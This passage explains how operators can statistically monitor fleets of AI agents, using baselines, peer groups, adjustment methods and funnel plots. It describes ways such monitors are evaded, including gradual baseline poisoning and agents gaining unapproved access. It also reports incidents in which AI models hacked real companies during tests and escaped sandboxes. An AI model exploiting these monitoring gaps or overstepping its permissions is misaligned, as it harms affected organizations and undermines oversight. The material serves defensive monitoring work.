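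In *United States v. Shonubi*, Newman (1997) threw out that sentence for the appeals court because the court required specific evidence of what Shonubi had done, and the data described what 117 other people had done. Newman left open whether such statistics might help once some specific evidence existed. *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), by Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, takes its title from the case. Tillers (2004), in *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?*, answers that, strictly speaking, it was not a crime for Shonubi, because a jury had already convicted him and the statistics affected only his punishment.

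Kotsoglou defends the requirement for specific evidence as a way of respecting personal autonomy, not as a scientific principle. That defense may not apply to software, because an operator can pause it without imprisoning anyone.

### Four yardsticks

An operator can compare an agent with other agents in the same role, with its own past behavior, with copies of the same model given the same task, or with a written rule.

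| Yardstick | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past | A sudden change, for instance after an outsider plants instructions | Misbehavior that was there from the start or grew slowly |
| Other agents in the same role | A lasting habit that agents with similar work don't have | Habits that the whole group shares, and differences in work within the role |
| Copies of the same model, given the same task | Effects of something particular to this agent, such as its memory or permissions | Faults in the model, and malicious instructions inside the task itself |
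| A written rule | Any breach the log records, however common | Harmful acts that nobody thought to forbid |

If A has opened outside files in about 20 tasks every month since the company created it, its score against its own past is near zero, whatever it does with the files. Comparing A with other agents in its role doesn't depend on A's history, so it could reveal a long-standing bad habit. But the role may be too broad, since some debugging agents repair isolated programs while others trace faults across the whole company.

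Giving copies of the agent the same task removes that difference. The copies will still vary somewhat by chance, so the operator needs several, and running ten costs about ten times as much as running one. This makes the method better suited to testing a particular suspicion than to routine monitoring.

A written rule needs no baseline at all, so a single forbidden file is a breach even if the agent's monthly count is average.

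The yardsticks are more useful in combination. If A's count doubles in a week and the other debugging agents' counts double too, the cause is probably something they share, such as a reorganization of the projects. If the others' counts stay the same, the cause is more likely to be A or its particular tasks. Neither A's own history nor a single month's peer comparison would be enough to tell these cases apart.

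### Three ways to adjust for the work

Case mix is the kind and difficulty of the work that an agent, a doctor or a hospital was given. To adjust for it, the operator estimates what a typical peer would have done with the same work and compares that estimate with what the agent did.

The simplest method is stratifying, which means sorting the agents or their tasks into similar groups and calculating a baseline for each group. This is how A's score fell to 0.5. If tasks are sorted instead, an agent with 300 debugging tasks and 100 others would be expected to open outside files in about 300 × 4.5% + 100 × 1.7%, or 15 tasks.

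Stratifying removes some flags and adds others. The fleet-wide limit of 17 tasks would flag about 63 of the 100 debugging agents in an ordinary month, and so many flags in one role should have made the operator doubt the baseline. With separate baselines and the same limit of 3 standard deviations, a debugging agent is flagged at 31 tasks and any other agent at 15. A summarizing agent with 16 tasks scores 2.9 against the whole fleet, just under the limit, but 3.5 against the 900 non-debugging agents.

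Groups soon become too small when they are divided by several factors. Five kinds of task, four levels of permission, three model versions and ten sets of instructions make 600 combinations, or fewer than two agents for each. Regression avoids this by using all the tasks together to estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the chance of an outside file. The operator then adds up the estimated chances for one agent's tasks to get that agent's expected count. This requires an assumption about how the factors combine, for example that broad permissions raise the odds by the same proportion in every kind of task.

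Hirsch, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling*, looked for neurology and psychiatry practices that prescribed too many "third level" drugs, the last of three categories in a German scheme that grades drugs by clinical evidence. They had about 150,000 prescriptions from 56 practices in the German state of Saarland. They used regression to estimate the chance of a third-level prescription from each patient's age, sex, general health and use of many drugs at once, then compared each practice's actual number of these prescriptions with its expected number.

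About a quarter of the practices were above the upper limit both before and after adjusting for the patients' recorded characteristics. The adjustment made little difference because those characteristics affected the choice of drug only slightly. Hirsch and colleagues got down to three outliers only by widening the limits to allow for the extra spread between practices. That may well be reasonable, but while regression explains part of a difference by the patients, wider limits allow for differences whose causes nobody has identified, which could include bad prescribing.

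The third method, reweighting, adjusts only the peers' record, so that it resembles the agent's. If A mostly did debugging, its peers' debugging tasks count for more and their other tasks for less, until the weighted mix of tasks matches A's. The best-known use of this method in monitoring concerns the police.

### A separate benchmark for each New York officer

Who an officer stops depends heavily on where and when the officer works. In a mostly Hispanic neighborhood, even an unbiased officer will probably stop mostly Hispanic people, so comparing officers with the citywide average would largely flag them for where they work. *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) instead builds a benchmark for each officer from colleagues' stops in similar circumstances, using data on 500,000 pedestrian stops in New York City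 in 2006.

The weights come from a propensity score, the probability p that this officer, rather than a colleague, made a stop with given characteristics. Each colleague's stop gets the weight p / (1 − p). Suppose an officer made 80 stops at night and 20 by day, while colleagues made 400 at night and 600 by day. The officer made 80 of the 480 night stops, so p is 1/6 and each colleague's night stop gets a weight of 0.2. By day, p is 20/620 and the weight is 1/30. The colleagues' weighted stops add up to 400 × 0.2 = 80 at night and 600 / 30 = 20 by day, the same mix as the officer's.

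Now suppose 60% of the people colleagues stop at night are black, compared with 40% of those they stop by day. Overall, 48% of the people they stop are black, but the weighted figure is 56%. An officer for whom the share is 58% is 10 points above the unweighted average but only 2 points above the weighted benchmark. With a single characteristic, stratifying would give the same answer. Reweighting becomes useful when stops differ in many ways and a statistical model has to estimate p.

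The model behind the weights may be wrong, so Ridgeway and MacDonald combined the weights with a regression. The resulting "doubly robust" estimate is approximately right if either the model or the regression is right, provided the data include the characteristics that matter.

Ridgeway and MacDonald also had to allow for the number of officers. If 3,000 officers all behaved like their benchmarks, about 68 would still score more than 2 standard deviations above them by chance. Ridgeway and MacDonald therefore set their limit by the false discovery rate, the share of flags expected to be false. If 100 officers score above 2, chance could account for 68 of them, so a flag at that level is weak evidence that an officer differs from the benchmark. If 5 officers score above 4, where chance would put about 0.1, nearly all 5 differ from their benchmarks. The limit depends on how many officers have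 high scores, as well as on how rare a high score would be for one officer.

Of nearly 3,000 officers who regularly took part in pedestrian stops, the method flagged 15 because black and Hispanic people made up a substantially larger share of their stops than predicted. A simple limit of 2 would flag 68 officers by luck alone. A police department can realistically investigate 15 officers with care.

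The 15 flagged officers may not all be biased, because an officer can differ from the benchmark for a reason that the data don't record, such as a description of a particular suspect. A false discovery here is a flagged officer who doesn't really differ from the benchmark. So a false discovery rate of 10% would not mean that 90% of the flagged officers were biased, and for agents it would not mean a precision of 90%. The method also can't find a bias that most of an officer's colleagues share.

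### When adjustment hides misbehavior

None of these methods can adjust for something the operator didn't record, or make up for a lack of comparable peers. If A is the only agent with access to the billing system, the operator can't learn from other agents what is usual there. Stratifying would leave A alone in its group, reweighting would rely on the few tasks that look similar, and regression would extrapolate from agents with different access. Regression is the most misleading of the three here because it still produces an ordinary-looking score.

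Adjusting for something the agent chose can hide misbehavior. Suppose agents with restricted access open outside files in 1.5% of their tasks and agents with broad access do so in 5%. One restricted agent obtains broad access without approval and then opens outside files in 20 tasks. Compared with other restricted agents, which average 6 such tasks, it scores about 5.8. But if the monitor adjusts for the access the agent now has, the expected count is 20 and the score is zero, even though the agent misbehaved by obtaining that access.

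The German study may contain a mild case of this. One of its factors was whether a patient took six or more drugs in at least two quarters of the year, which depends partly on the doctors who prescribed them. A practice that prescribes too much will have more such patients, so the regression will predict more third-level drugs for it. The effect was small, since these patients' odds of a third-level prescription were only about 5% higher. Police officers may likewise have some choice about where they patrol. If an officer goes to a street to stop black pedestrians, a benchmark based on colleagues' stops on that street will hide part of the bias.

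An operator can largely avoid the problem by adjusting only for conditions that were fixed before the agent started work. Six factors matter for most fleets:

- **Task.** Use the type and difficulty recorded when the company assigned the task. The agent's own description of the task, or the number of steps it took, may reflect what it decided to do.
- **Tools.** Adjust for the tools the operator provided, not for those the agent called or installed.
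- **Permissions.** Use the permissions that someone approved at the start.
- **Model version.** An agent doesn't choose its version, but a new version may bring a new fault. Comparing agents only within versions would hide it, so the versions also need comparing with each other.
- **Instructions.** Different instructions legitimately lead to different behavior. They can also cause misbehavior, for example by rewarding speed so heavily that agents skip approvals.
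- **User.** Some people's requests need more outside files than others. But if one user is steering agents into files they shouldn't open, adjusting for the user removes the evidence.

Adjusting for the last three can hide misbehavior even though the agent had no say in them, so it helps to keep both the adjusted and unadjusted scores. A large gap between the two suggests that the version, instructions or user deserves a closer look. The company had assigned A the debugging work, so adjusting for it was legitimate. If A could choose its own tasks, the company would also have to ask why it chose those.

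### Peer groups and baselines in the AEBA draft

There is no established standard for setting up these comparisons for AI agents. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) is a detailed proposal published in April 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft has a single author, from the company CyberSecAI, has no standing as a standard, and was due to expire on 17 October 2026. It illustrates its design with an invented attack on a shopping agent and reports no tests.

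AEBA requires a monitor to keep two baselines for each agent and calculate deviation from both. Sharif recommends a rolling window of 24 hours for the short-term baseline and 90 days for the long-term one. The long-term baseline defends against baseline poisoning, in which an attacker changes an agent's behavior so gradually that each day looks like the day before. Suppose an attacker steadily raises an agent's rate of outside files over 90 days, from 8 tasks a month to 20. The last 24 hours will look normal compared with the day before, but the current rate of 20 will be well above the 90-day average of 14. Under the draft, a large gap between the two baselines is itself a warning sign.

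The protection is temporary because if the agent stays at 20 for another 90 days, its long-term average will also be 20. Sharif therefore adds a comparison with peers, which an attacker can't shift by changing one agent.

The 24-hour window works for measures such as tool calls, when an agent makes thousands a day. But an agent in the fleet completes only about 13 tasks a day, and if it opens outside files in 2% of them, it opens none on about three days in four. A baseline for rare behavior needs a longer window or data from many agents.

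A peer group in AEBA is a set of agents with a common purpose, deployment, framework or role. An authority that the monitor trusts must sign a list of the members that also states the group's purpose and the dates when the list is valid. The signature is meant to stop an agent from claiming to belong to a group with a looser baseline. For example, a summarizing agent that opened outside files in 25 tasks would score about 7 in its own group but only 1.7 among the debugging agents.

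A signature proves who put an agent in a group, but not that the group is a fair comparison. The company could truthfully group A with all 1,000 agents in its deployment, where it would score 4.3, or with the 100 agents in its role, where it would score 0.5. Both groups would satisfy the draft's definition.

The draft is more concrete about changes in the work. It requires a signed record whenever someone changes an agent's code, its model version or the software it depends on. An abrupt shift in behavior counts as suspicious if no such record precedes it, since a recorded change could be an innocent explanation. These records would help an operator adjust for model version, although an approved update can still contain a fault. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA can't detect an agent whose malicious behavior always stays within its baseline, and recommends also checking models and other components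 before deployment.

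## When the comparison group is a bad standard

Comparing agent A with other debugging agents was fairer, but agents with the same role and similar work can still be a bad standard. The monitor may miscount what they do, or most of them may misbehave in the same way. They may be so alike that their agreement proves little, and what is normal for them can change after the operator measures it.

### Doctors who seemed to work 100 hours a week

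Medicare pays doctors for each service under a billing code, and many codes imply an amount of time. In 2012 a doctor seeing a new patient could bill $31.09 for a visit that typically takes 10 minutes or $145.81 for one that takes an hour. Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, added up the time implied by everything each doctor billed. They flagged anyone who would have had to spend more than 100 hours a week on these Medicare patients alone. They flagged about 2,300 doctors, or 3% of those who billed for at least 20 hours a week.

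Earlier researchers looked for doctors who billed more than their peers, but couldn't fully separate overbilling from having sicker patients. Fang and Gong instead check whether the hours implied by a doctor's billing exceed a limit on weekly working time. This avoids the problem because a week has 168 hours no matter how sick the patients are. But the check works only if the recorded services and the time assigned to each are accurate.

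Matsumoto (2020), a published comment on the paper, showed that Fang and Gong's estimates were wrong for many doctors. Medicare's fee for cataract surgery also covers 90 days of follow-up care. Often one doctor operates and another provides the follow-up, and both bill under the same code. Some follow-up doctors entered the number of days where others entered the number of services, apparently because the companies that process Medicare claims in different areas had different preferences. Fang and Gong's method therefore treated 90 days of follow-up as 90 operations, and credited the doctor with 766.8 of the units Medicare uses to measure doctors' work instead of about 1.7.

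The error was visible in the payments. On follow-up claims under the main cataract code, flagged doctors recorded an average of 39 services, compared with 10 for busy doctors who weren't flagged, but Medicare paid the flagged doctors only about 10% more per claim ($56 against $51). Matsumoto also examined 199 flagged doctors who had billed for this kind of eye care. On average, they appeared to have performed 2,738 of these services on about 70 patients. When Matsumoto counted at most one service per patient per day, only 5 of the 199 were still above 100 hours.

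Fang and Gong also made coding errors, and some service times they described as objective measurements came from an interim report written before the measuring began. With corrected times and counts, Matsumoto's estimate of the number of flagged doctors fell by 63%, from 2,614 to 975. Among the doctors Fang and Gong originally flagged, the number fell by 55%.

In their 2020 reply, Fang and Gong conceded the errors and the overcounting but disputed how large the overcount was. Matsumoto had detailed claims for only 5% of Medicare patients and had scaled them up, which adds noise, so a doctor who billed exactly the 100-hour limit would appear to exceed it about half the time. After correcting the times and the code, Fang and Gong flagged 1,845 doctors for 2012 instead of 2,292, and 1,683 for 2013 instead of 2,120, a drop of about 20% in each year.

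The objection about noise is fair, but the 20% figure doesn't rebut Matsumoto's main point, because the recount used the same numbers of services. Optometrists made up 2.6% of the doctors in the recount but 31% of those flagged for 2012. They rarely perform cataract surgery but often look after patients who have had it, so overcounting follow-up care would produce this pattern. The true number of flags is probably well below 1,845. It is unknown how many of those doctors overbilled, because neither side audited them.

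An agent's log can mislead in the same way. Suppose the company updates its search tool, and the new version logs every file it lists as if the agent had opened it. If 12 of A's 20 tasks contain only these listings, A opened outside files in the other 8. The operator might notice that the high counts all come from agents with the new tool, or that A read no more data than agents with half its count.

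### Misbehavior that most of the group shares

AI companies test their models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In 2026 several companies found that models had broken into real systems instead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that found three such incidents across six of 141,006 test runs. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

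Meta confirmed a breach a week later and, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that its model acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies." In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three websites in May, also during an Irregular test. A Google executive explained in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that the model had guessed the credentials and treated the sites as part of the exercise.

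Comparing these companies' models with each other would have shown nothing unusual about any of them. How much the incidents reveal about the models is harder to tell, because they all stemmed from one firm's faulty set-up. Irregular's explanation, quoted by CyberScoop, was that the models mainly believed they were in simulations. Anthropic at first largely agreed, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

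Later evidence makes that explanation look incomplete. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted signs that a system was real in ways that justified continuing. Researchers re-ran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points in its incident where there were clearer signs that the target was real. It usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The UK AI Security Institute had also tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

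Whether such behavior counts as common depends on the comparison group. It occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, and those six might well stand out from the rest. But four of them were runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test, and all four attacked the same real company, so none of the four would stand out if compared only with the other three.

In one test, Anthropic's models ran in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, that the testers had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) also reports the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

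Suppose an operator gives each agent 100 such scenarios, and one Mythos 5 agent leaves the sandbox in 39 of them. Its deviation score depends on the company it keeps:

| Comparison group | Average per 100 scenarios | Standard deviation | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Mythos 5 | 39 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 agents | 3.3 | 1.8 | 20 |
| Half Mythos 5, half Opus 5.5 | 21.2 | 18.2 | 1.0 |

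The agent is average among its copies. With a limit of 3, a copy would have to leave the sandbox in 54 scenarios before the monitor flagged it. A copy that never left would score −8, so a monitor that flags unusually low counts as well as high ones would flag the only agent that behaved properly. Mixing in Opus 5.5 agents hardly helps if the operator estimates the spread from the mixed group, because that spread then includes the difference between the two models.

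The operator can detect a fault like this by comparing whole groups, as in these figures for three models. Another sign is a very low score for an agent whose trajectory shows that it simply followed its instructions.

### Ten copies and one opinion

When ten agents handle a task the same way, their agreement suggests that the way is right only if they make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model may not, because they share their training and often their instructions.

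Suppose a task can be done in two ways, only one of them acceptable, and each of ten agents picks the acceptable way 80% of the time. All ten pick the same way. If they chose independently, the odds that this way is acceptable are 0.8¹⁰ to 0.2¹⁰, or about a million to one. If they always choose alike, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, the same as for one agent.

Real copies fall somewhere in between. If all ten make one shared choice on 90% of tasks and choose independently on the other 10%, the odds are (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) to (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2¹⁰), or about 4.06 to 1, barely higher than the 4 to 1 from a single agent.

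Different models are more independent than copies of one model, but they still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, covers more than 350 models, using their answers on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

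Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key will cause many models to be marked wrong for the same answer. The models are also less varied than their number suggests. At least six of those listed are Qwen models of the same size and architecture, with different names and accuracies between 40% and 44%.

How often two models agree is a misleading measure of similarity on its own, because accurate models will often agree by both being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, introduces a measure that corrects for this. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓, or 52% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, which is halfway from 52% to 100%, their similarity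 is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

Goel and colleagues then had some models grade others' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. An operator who has one AI model review another's flagged work may therefore get a more lenient reviewer than intended. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies used older models and mostly exam-style questions, so they can't show how strongly today's agents' actions are correlated. But they give no reason to expect better models to be more independent.

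A copy of an agent can be a useful and somewhat independent reviewer if it sees what the agent did but not the agent's explanation. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from its incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognize that the system was real. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning would have missed the incident, because it came to believe that everything was simulated.

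An operator can test whether agents make mistakes independently by giving them tasks with known answers. If ten agents each fail 20% of such tasks independently, all ten will fail the same task about once in 10 million. If all ten fail together several times in 100 tasks, their errors are so correlated that their agreement is in effect no stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

Even a weak correlation between agents makes a baseline less certain than the size of the group suggests. If the counts for n agents have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 agents give about the same precision as 20 independent ones.

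### A baseline that moves

Replacing a model can immediately make a baseline wrong. Suppose the operator built the sandbox baseline from Mythos 5 agents and then moved them all to Mythos 5.2. An outsider takes over one of the updated agents, and it leaves the sandbox in 20 of 100 scenarios. It scores −3.9 against the old baseline, which makes it look exceptionally careful, but 9.8 against other Mythos 5.2 agents.

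Baselines can also go out of date gradually, as users bring new kinds of work or an agent accumulates notes from earlier tasks. An operator can keep updating the baseline, but misbehavior may then become part of it.

A monitor that compares an agent with its own past can miss a gradual change. Suppose the agent starts at the fleet's average of 8 tasks with outside files a month, and each month its baseline moves a quarter of the way toward its latest count. Someone then makes the agent open outside files in one more task every month. The baseline rises too, and the gap between it and the latest count settles at 1 / 0.25, or 4 tasks. With a standard deviation of 2.8, the agent's score stays around 1.4, below the limit of 3. After two years the agent opens outside files in 32 tasks a month, and the monitor has raised no flags except in an occasional month when the count was high by chance.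 With a baseline fixed at 8, the monitor would have flagged the agent after nine months, when its count reached 17.

The fixed baseline fails when the agents' legitimate work changes. If the company splits its projects and every agent then legitimately needs outside files in an average of 16 tasks a month, a limit of 17 will flag about 430 of the 1,000 agents every month until somebody changes it. The adaptive baseline will be within 1.5 tasks of the new average after six updates.

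No single update speed solves both problems. If the baseline moves only a tenth of the way each month, the fastest steady increase that stays under the limit falls from about 2.1 tasks a month to 0.8. But six months after the projects split, the baseline is still more than 4 tasks too low. The AEBA draft's short and long windows are one compromise. Another is to keep the baseline fixed until a recorded change, such as a new model or a reorganization, and then re-estimate it from runs that someone has checked.

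The checking matters because including misbehaving agents in the reference distribution can make each of them harder to detect, even if nothing drifts. Suppose an attacker controls 10 of 100 agents, and each of the 10 opens outside files in 25 tasks while the others average 8. Measured against the well-behaved agents, each of the 10 would score about 6. But if the operator includes all 100 agents, the average rises to 9.7 and the standard deviation to about 6, so the 10 score only 2.6 and none is flagged.

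Keeping dated copies of old baselines helps an operator notice gradual changes. If this month's agents look normal against last month's baseline but strange against last year's, the operator has to find out whether the work, the model or the agents' conduct has changed.

### Checks that don't depend on the peers

An operator can compare the whole group with an outside standard, such as a different model doing the same work, a sample of tasks carefully done by a person, or a written rule. The standard has to be independent of whatever might have caused the whole group to go wrong. Comparing Gemini with Claude in Irregular's tests would have missed the problem, even though they come from different companies, because both were working under the same faulty set-up.

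An operator can test both the monitor and the agents with tasks for which the operator already knows what a well-behaved agent would do. To test the monitor, the operator runs a task that opens exactly one outside file and checks that the count of outside files opened rises by one. A similar test on one patient's cataract follow-up would have exposed the 90 phantom operations. To test the agents, the operator gives them tasks in which the easy route is forbidden and counts how many agents take it.

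Such cases cover only the situations somebody has thought of. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, and its tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It has since added such an exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their behavior in a real system could be better or worse.

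The operator can set an absolute limit for acts that are wrong however common they are, so that one occurrence raises a flag regardless of what peers do. Anthropic used a similar method to look for more incidents after finding a fourth. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Neither step relied on a model behaving differently from its copies. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. An absolute limit still depends on complete and accurate records, as Fang and Gong's 100-hour limit did.

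The limit should also apply to an agent's actions, regardless of the reasons it gives. For the fleet, the operator could flag any agent that opens another project's customer records without approval.

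## Setting the limits beyond which an agent is flagged

An absolute limit works for customer records, but opening other outside files is often legitimate, so for those the operator has to decide how far above the baseline an agent can go before someone investigates. A lower limit catches more misbehavior but makes investigators spend more time on honest agents. Health regulators face the same choice with hospitals, whose death rates are never zero and vary by chance from year to year.

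### Why rankings mislead

If an operator ranks the agents each month by how often they open outside files and investigates the top ten, there will be ten suspects whether fifty agents are misbehaving or none. American health plans have similarly used percentile cut-offs to sort doctors by cost. Adams, McGlynn and colleagues object in *Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles* (2010) that these cut-offs ignore statistical uncertainty.

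Agents that have done little work also tend to fill the top of a ranking. Suppose 100 agents complete 40 tasks a month while the other 900 complete 400, and each task has a 2% chance of involving an outside file. About 19 of the 100 will open outside files in at least two tasks, a rate of 5% or more. A busy agent needs 20 such tasks to reach 5%, and in most months none of the 900 does. The less busy agents therefore take almost all the highest places, although all 1,000 behave identically.

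A big gap between the highest and lowest rates is weak evidence until someone has worked out how big a gap to expect by chance. In a fleet of 1,000 identical agents with 400 tasks each, the highest count in a typical month is about 18 and the lowest is 0 or 1. Medical researchers once had little idea how large a gap chance could produce. In *What Is Too Much Variation?* (1990), Diehr, Cain and colleagues simulated surgery in the counties of Washington State, assuming that every county had the same underlying rate. The simulated rates still differed surprisingly widely, especially for rare operations and small populations, and when the same patient could be admitted more than once. But when they reanalyzed five published studies, the differences were usually too large for chance alone.

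### Reading a funnel plot

*Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) recommends a graph that shows how much variation to expect from chance. Each hospital or agent is a point. Its height is the indicator, such as the share of tasks involving an outside file, and its horizontal position is the precision of that measurement, usually represented by the number of cases. A horizontal line marks the target, and curved limits above and below it narrow toward the right, because chance causes less variation when there are more cases.

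The indicator has to be related to conduct. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) define a performance indicator as a summary measurement "intended to be related to" an institution's quality, so a measurement can meet the definition without actually being related to quality. The target it is compared with can be an external standard or the group's average. HQIP's *Detection and management of outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), guidance for comparing British hospitals, suggests that auditors who use an average could leave out the hospital they are judging, so that it doesn't influence its own target. Leaving out the agent being judged makes almost no difference in a group of 1,000, but it can make a large difference in a group of five.

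For a proportion, the limits are

p ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the target, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for the 95% limits and 3.09 for the 99.8% limits. If chance is the only source of variation, about 95% of points lie inside the first pair and 99.8% inside the second. HQIP calls a result beyond 2 standard deviations an "alert" and one beyond 3 an "alarm", which are nearly the same limits.

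For an agent with 400 tasks and a target of 2%, the upper 99.8% limit is 4.2%, so the agent is still flagged once it opens outside files in 17 tasks. For an agent with only 40 tasks, the limit rises to 8.8%, which it passes at 4 tasks. Both lower limits are below zero, so neither agent can be flagged for opening outside files too rarely. An operator worried about agents that skip necessary reading needs more data or a different measure.

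The formula assumes that scores follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Scores based on small counts don't, because counts can't fall below zero but can go far above the average. If scores were normal, chance would produce agent A's fleet-wide score of 4.3 about once in 110,000 months, not once in 4,700. About 1 honest agent in 1,000 would exceed the upper 99.8% limit each month, but the actual number is about 3 in 1,000 with 400 tasks and about 8 in 1,000 with 40 tasks.

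Calculating the exact binomial probabilities fixes most of this. For the agent with 40 tasks, a limit of 5 flags 1.2 honest agents in 1,000, and a limit of 6 flags about one in 7,000. No whole-number limit flags exactly one in 1,000. *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (Manktelow and Seaton, 2012) examines this problem, which affects counts in general. An operator can also transform the counts so that their distribution is closer to normal. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) uses the score 2(√O − √E), where O is the observed count and E is the expected count. This gives A a score of 3.3, which a normal distribution would produce about once in 2,000 months. That is still wrong, but much closer to the true rate than once in 110,000.

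### More spread than chance produces

So far we have assumed that every honest agent has the same underlying rate. In practice their rates differ, as the habitual checkers' did, and adjusting for role removes only some of the difference. Statisticians call the extra spread overdispersion. In hospitals, Spiegelhalter and colleagues trace it to causes including poor adjustment for patients' illnesses, differences in policy, and real differences in quality of care. When the number of cases is very large, even differences too small to matter show up clearly.

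To estimate overdispersion, the operator squares every agent's deviation score and takes the average, usually written φ. If all the variation is due to chance, φ is about 1. If scores spread twice as widely as chance predicts, φ is 4, because it measures variance, the square of the standard deviation. Hirsch and colleagues got a φ of 32 for their 56 German practices, when chance alone should give a value below about 1.4, so the practices' scores spread more than five times as widely as chance predicts.

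Misbehaving agents can inflate this estimate, as they can the baseline. If 990 honest agents vary only by chance and 10 misbehaving agents each score 10, φ rises from 1 to about 2. The operator can limit this effect by trimming, which leaves the most extreme scores out of the calculation, or by Winsorizing, which keeps every agent but makes the extreme scores less extreme. Winsorizing at 10% replaces the highest tenth of the scores with the score at the edge of that tenth, and does the same at the bottom. The 10 misbehaving agents then raise φ only from 0.68 to 0.70.

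Winsorizing also makes the estimate too low, giving 0.68 when the true value for the honest agents is 1. A correction factor exists, but Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that it made the limits rather wide, and they generally left it out.

Overdispersion greatly increases false alarms. Suppose the fleet's scores are normally distributed but, after the adjustment for role, still spread twice as widely as chance predicts. The upper 99.8% limit, 3.09, should flag about 1 honest agent in 1,000 each month. Instead it flags about 61 in 1,000, because it is only 1.55 of the scores' actual standard deviations above average.

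Halving every score brings the number back to about 1. But this has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and doubling the limit to 6.18, so misbehaving agents have to deviate twice as far from their peers before they are flagged. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 agents misbehave, and this adds 5 to each one's original score. For an agent whose role averages 6.9 tasks with outside files a month, that is about 13 extra such tasks a month.

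| Limit on the original score | Honest agents flagged, of 990 | Misbehaving agents flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 61 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6.18 (scores divided by two) | 1 | 3 |

Dividing by two removes 60 false alarms but causes about five cases to be missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an investigation costs and how much harm a missed agent can do. HQIP advises auditors to weigh the two kinds of error instead of treating the usual limits as fixed. If an agent can delete customer records, 23 false alarms a month may be acceptable in order to catch 7 of the 10.

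Explaining the excess spread is better than widening the limits to allow for it. If the operator recorded which projects share code, and adjusting for this reduced the spread from twice what chance would produce to 1.5 times, a limit that flagged 1 honest agent would catch about 6 of the 10 misbehaving agents instead of 3. HQIP recommends that auditors keep trying to explain excess variation even after they have widened the limits.

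### Widening the limits or modeling the differences

Dividing scores by two is a multiplicative correction. It multiplies the variance due to chance by φ, so the limits become p ± z × √(φ p(1 − p) / n). A random-effects model instead assumes that honest agents' underlying rates vary around the average with a standard deviation τ. The limits become p ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + τ²).

The two corrections can give the same limits for an agent with a typical workload but very different limits for agents with more or less work. If scores spread twice as widely as chance predicts at 400 tasks, τ is about 1.2 percentage points, and the upper 99.8% limits are as follows.

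| Tasks | Chance only | Variance multiplied by φ | Random effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.8% | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| 400 | 4.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 4,000 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

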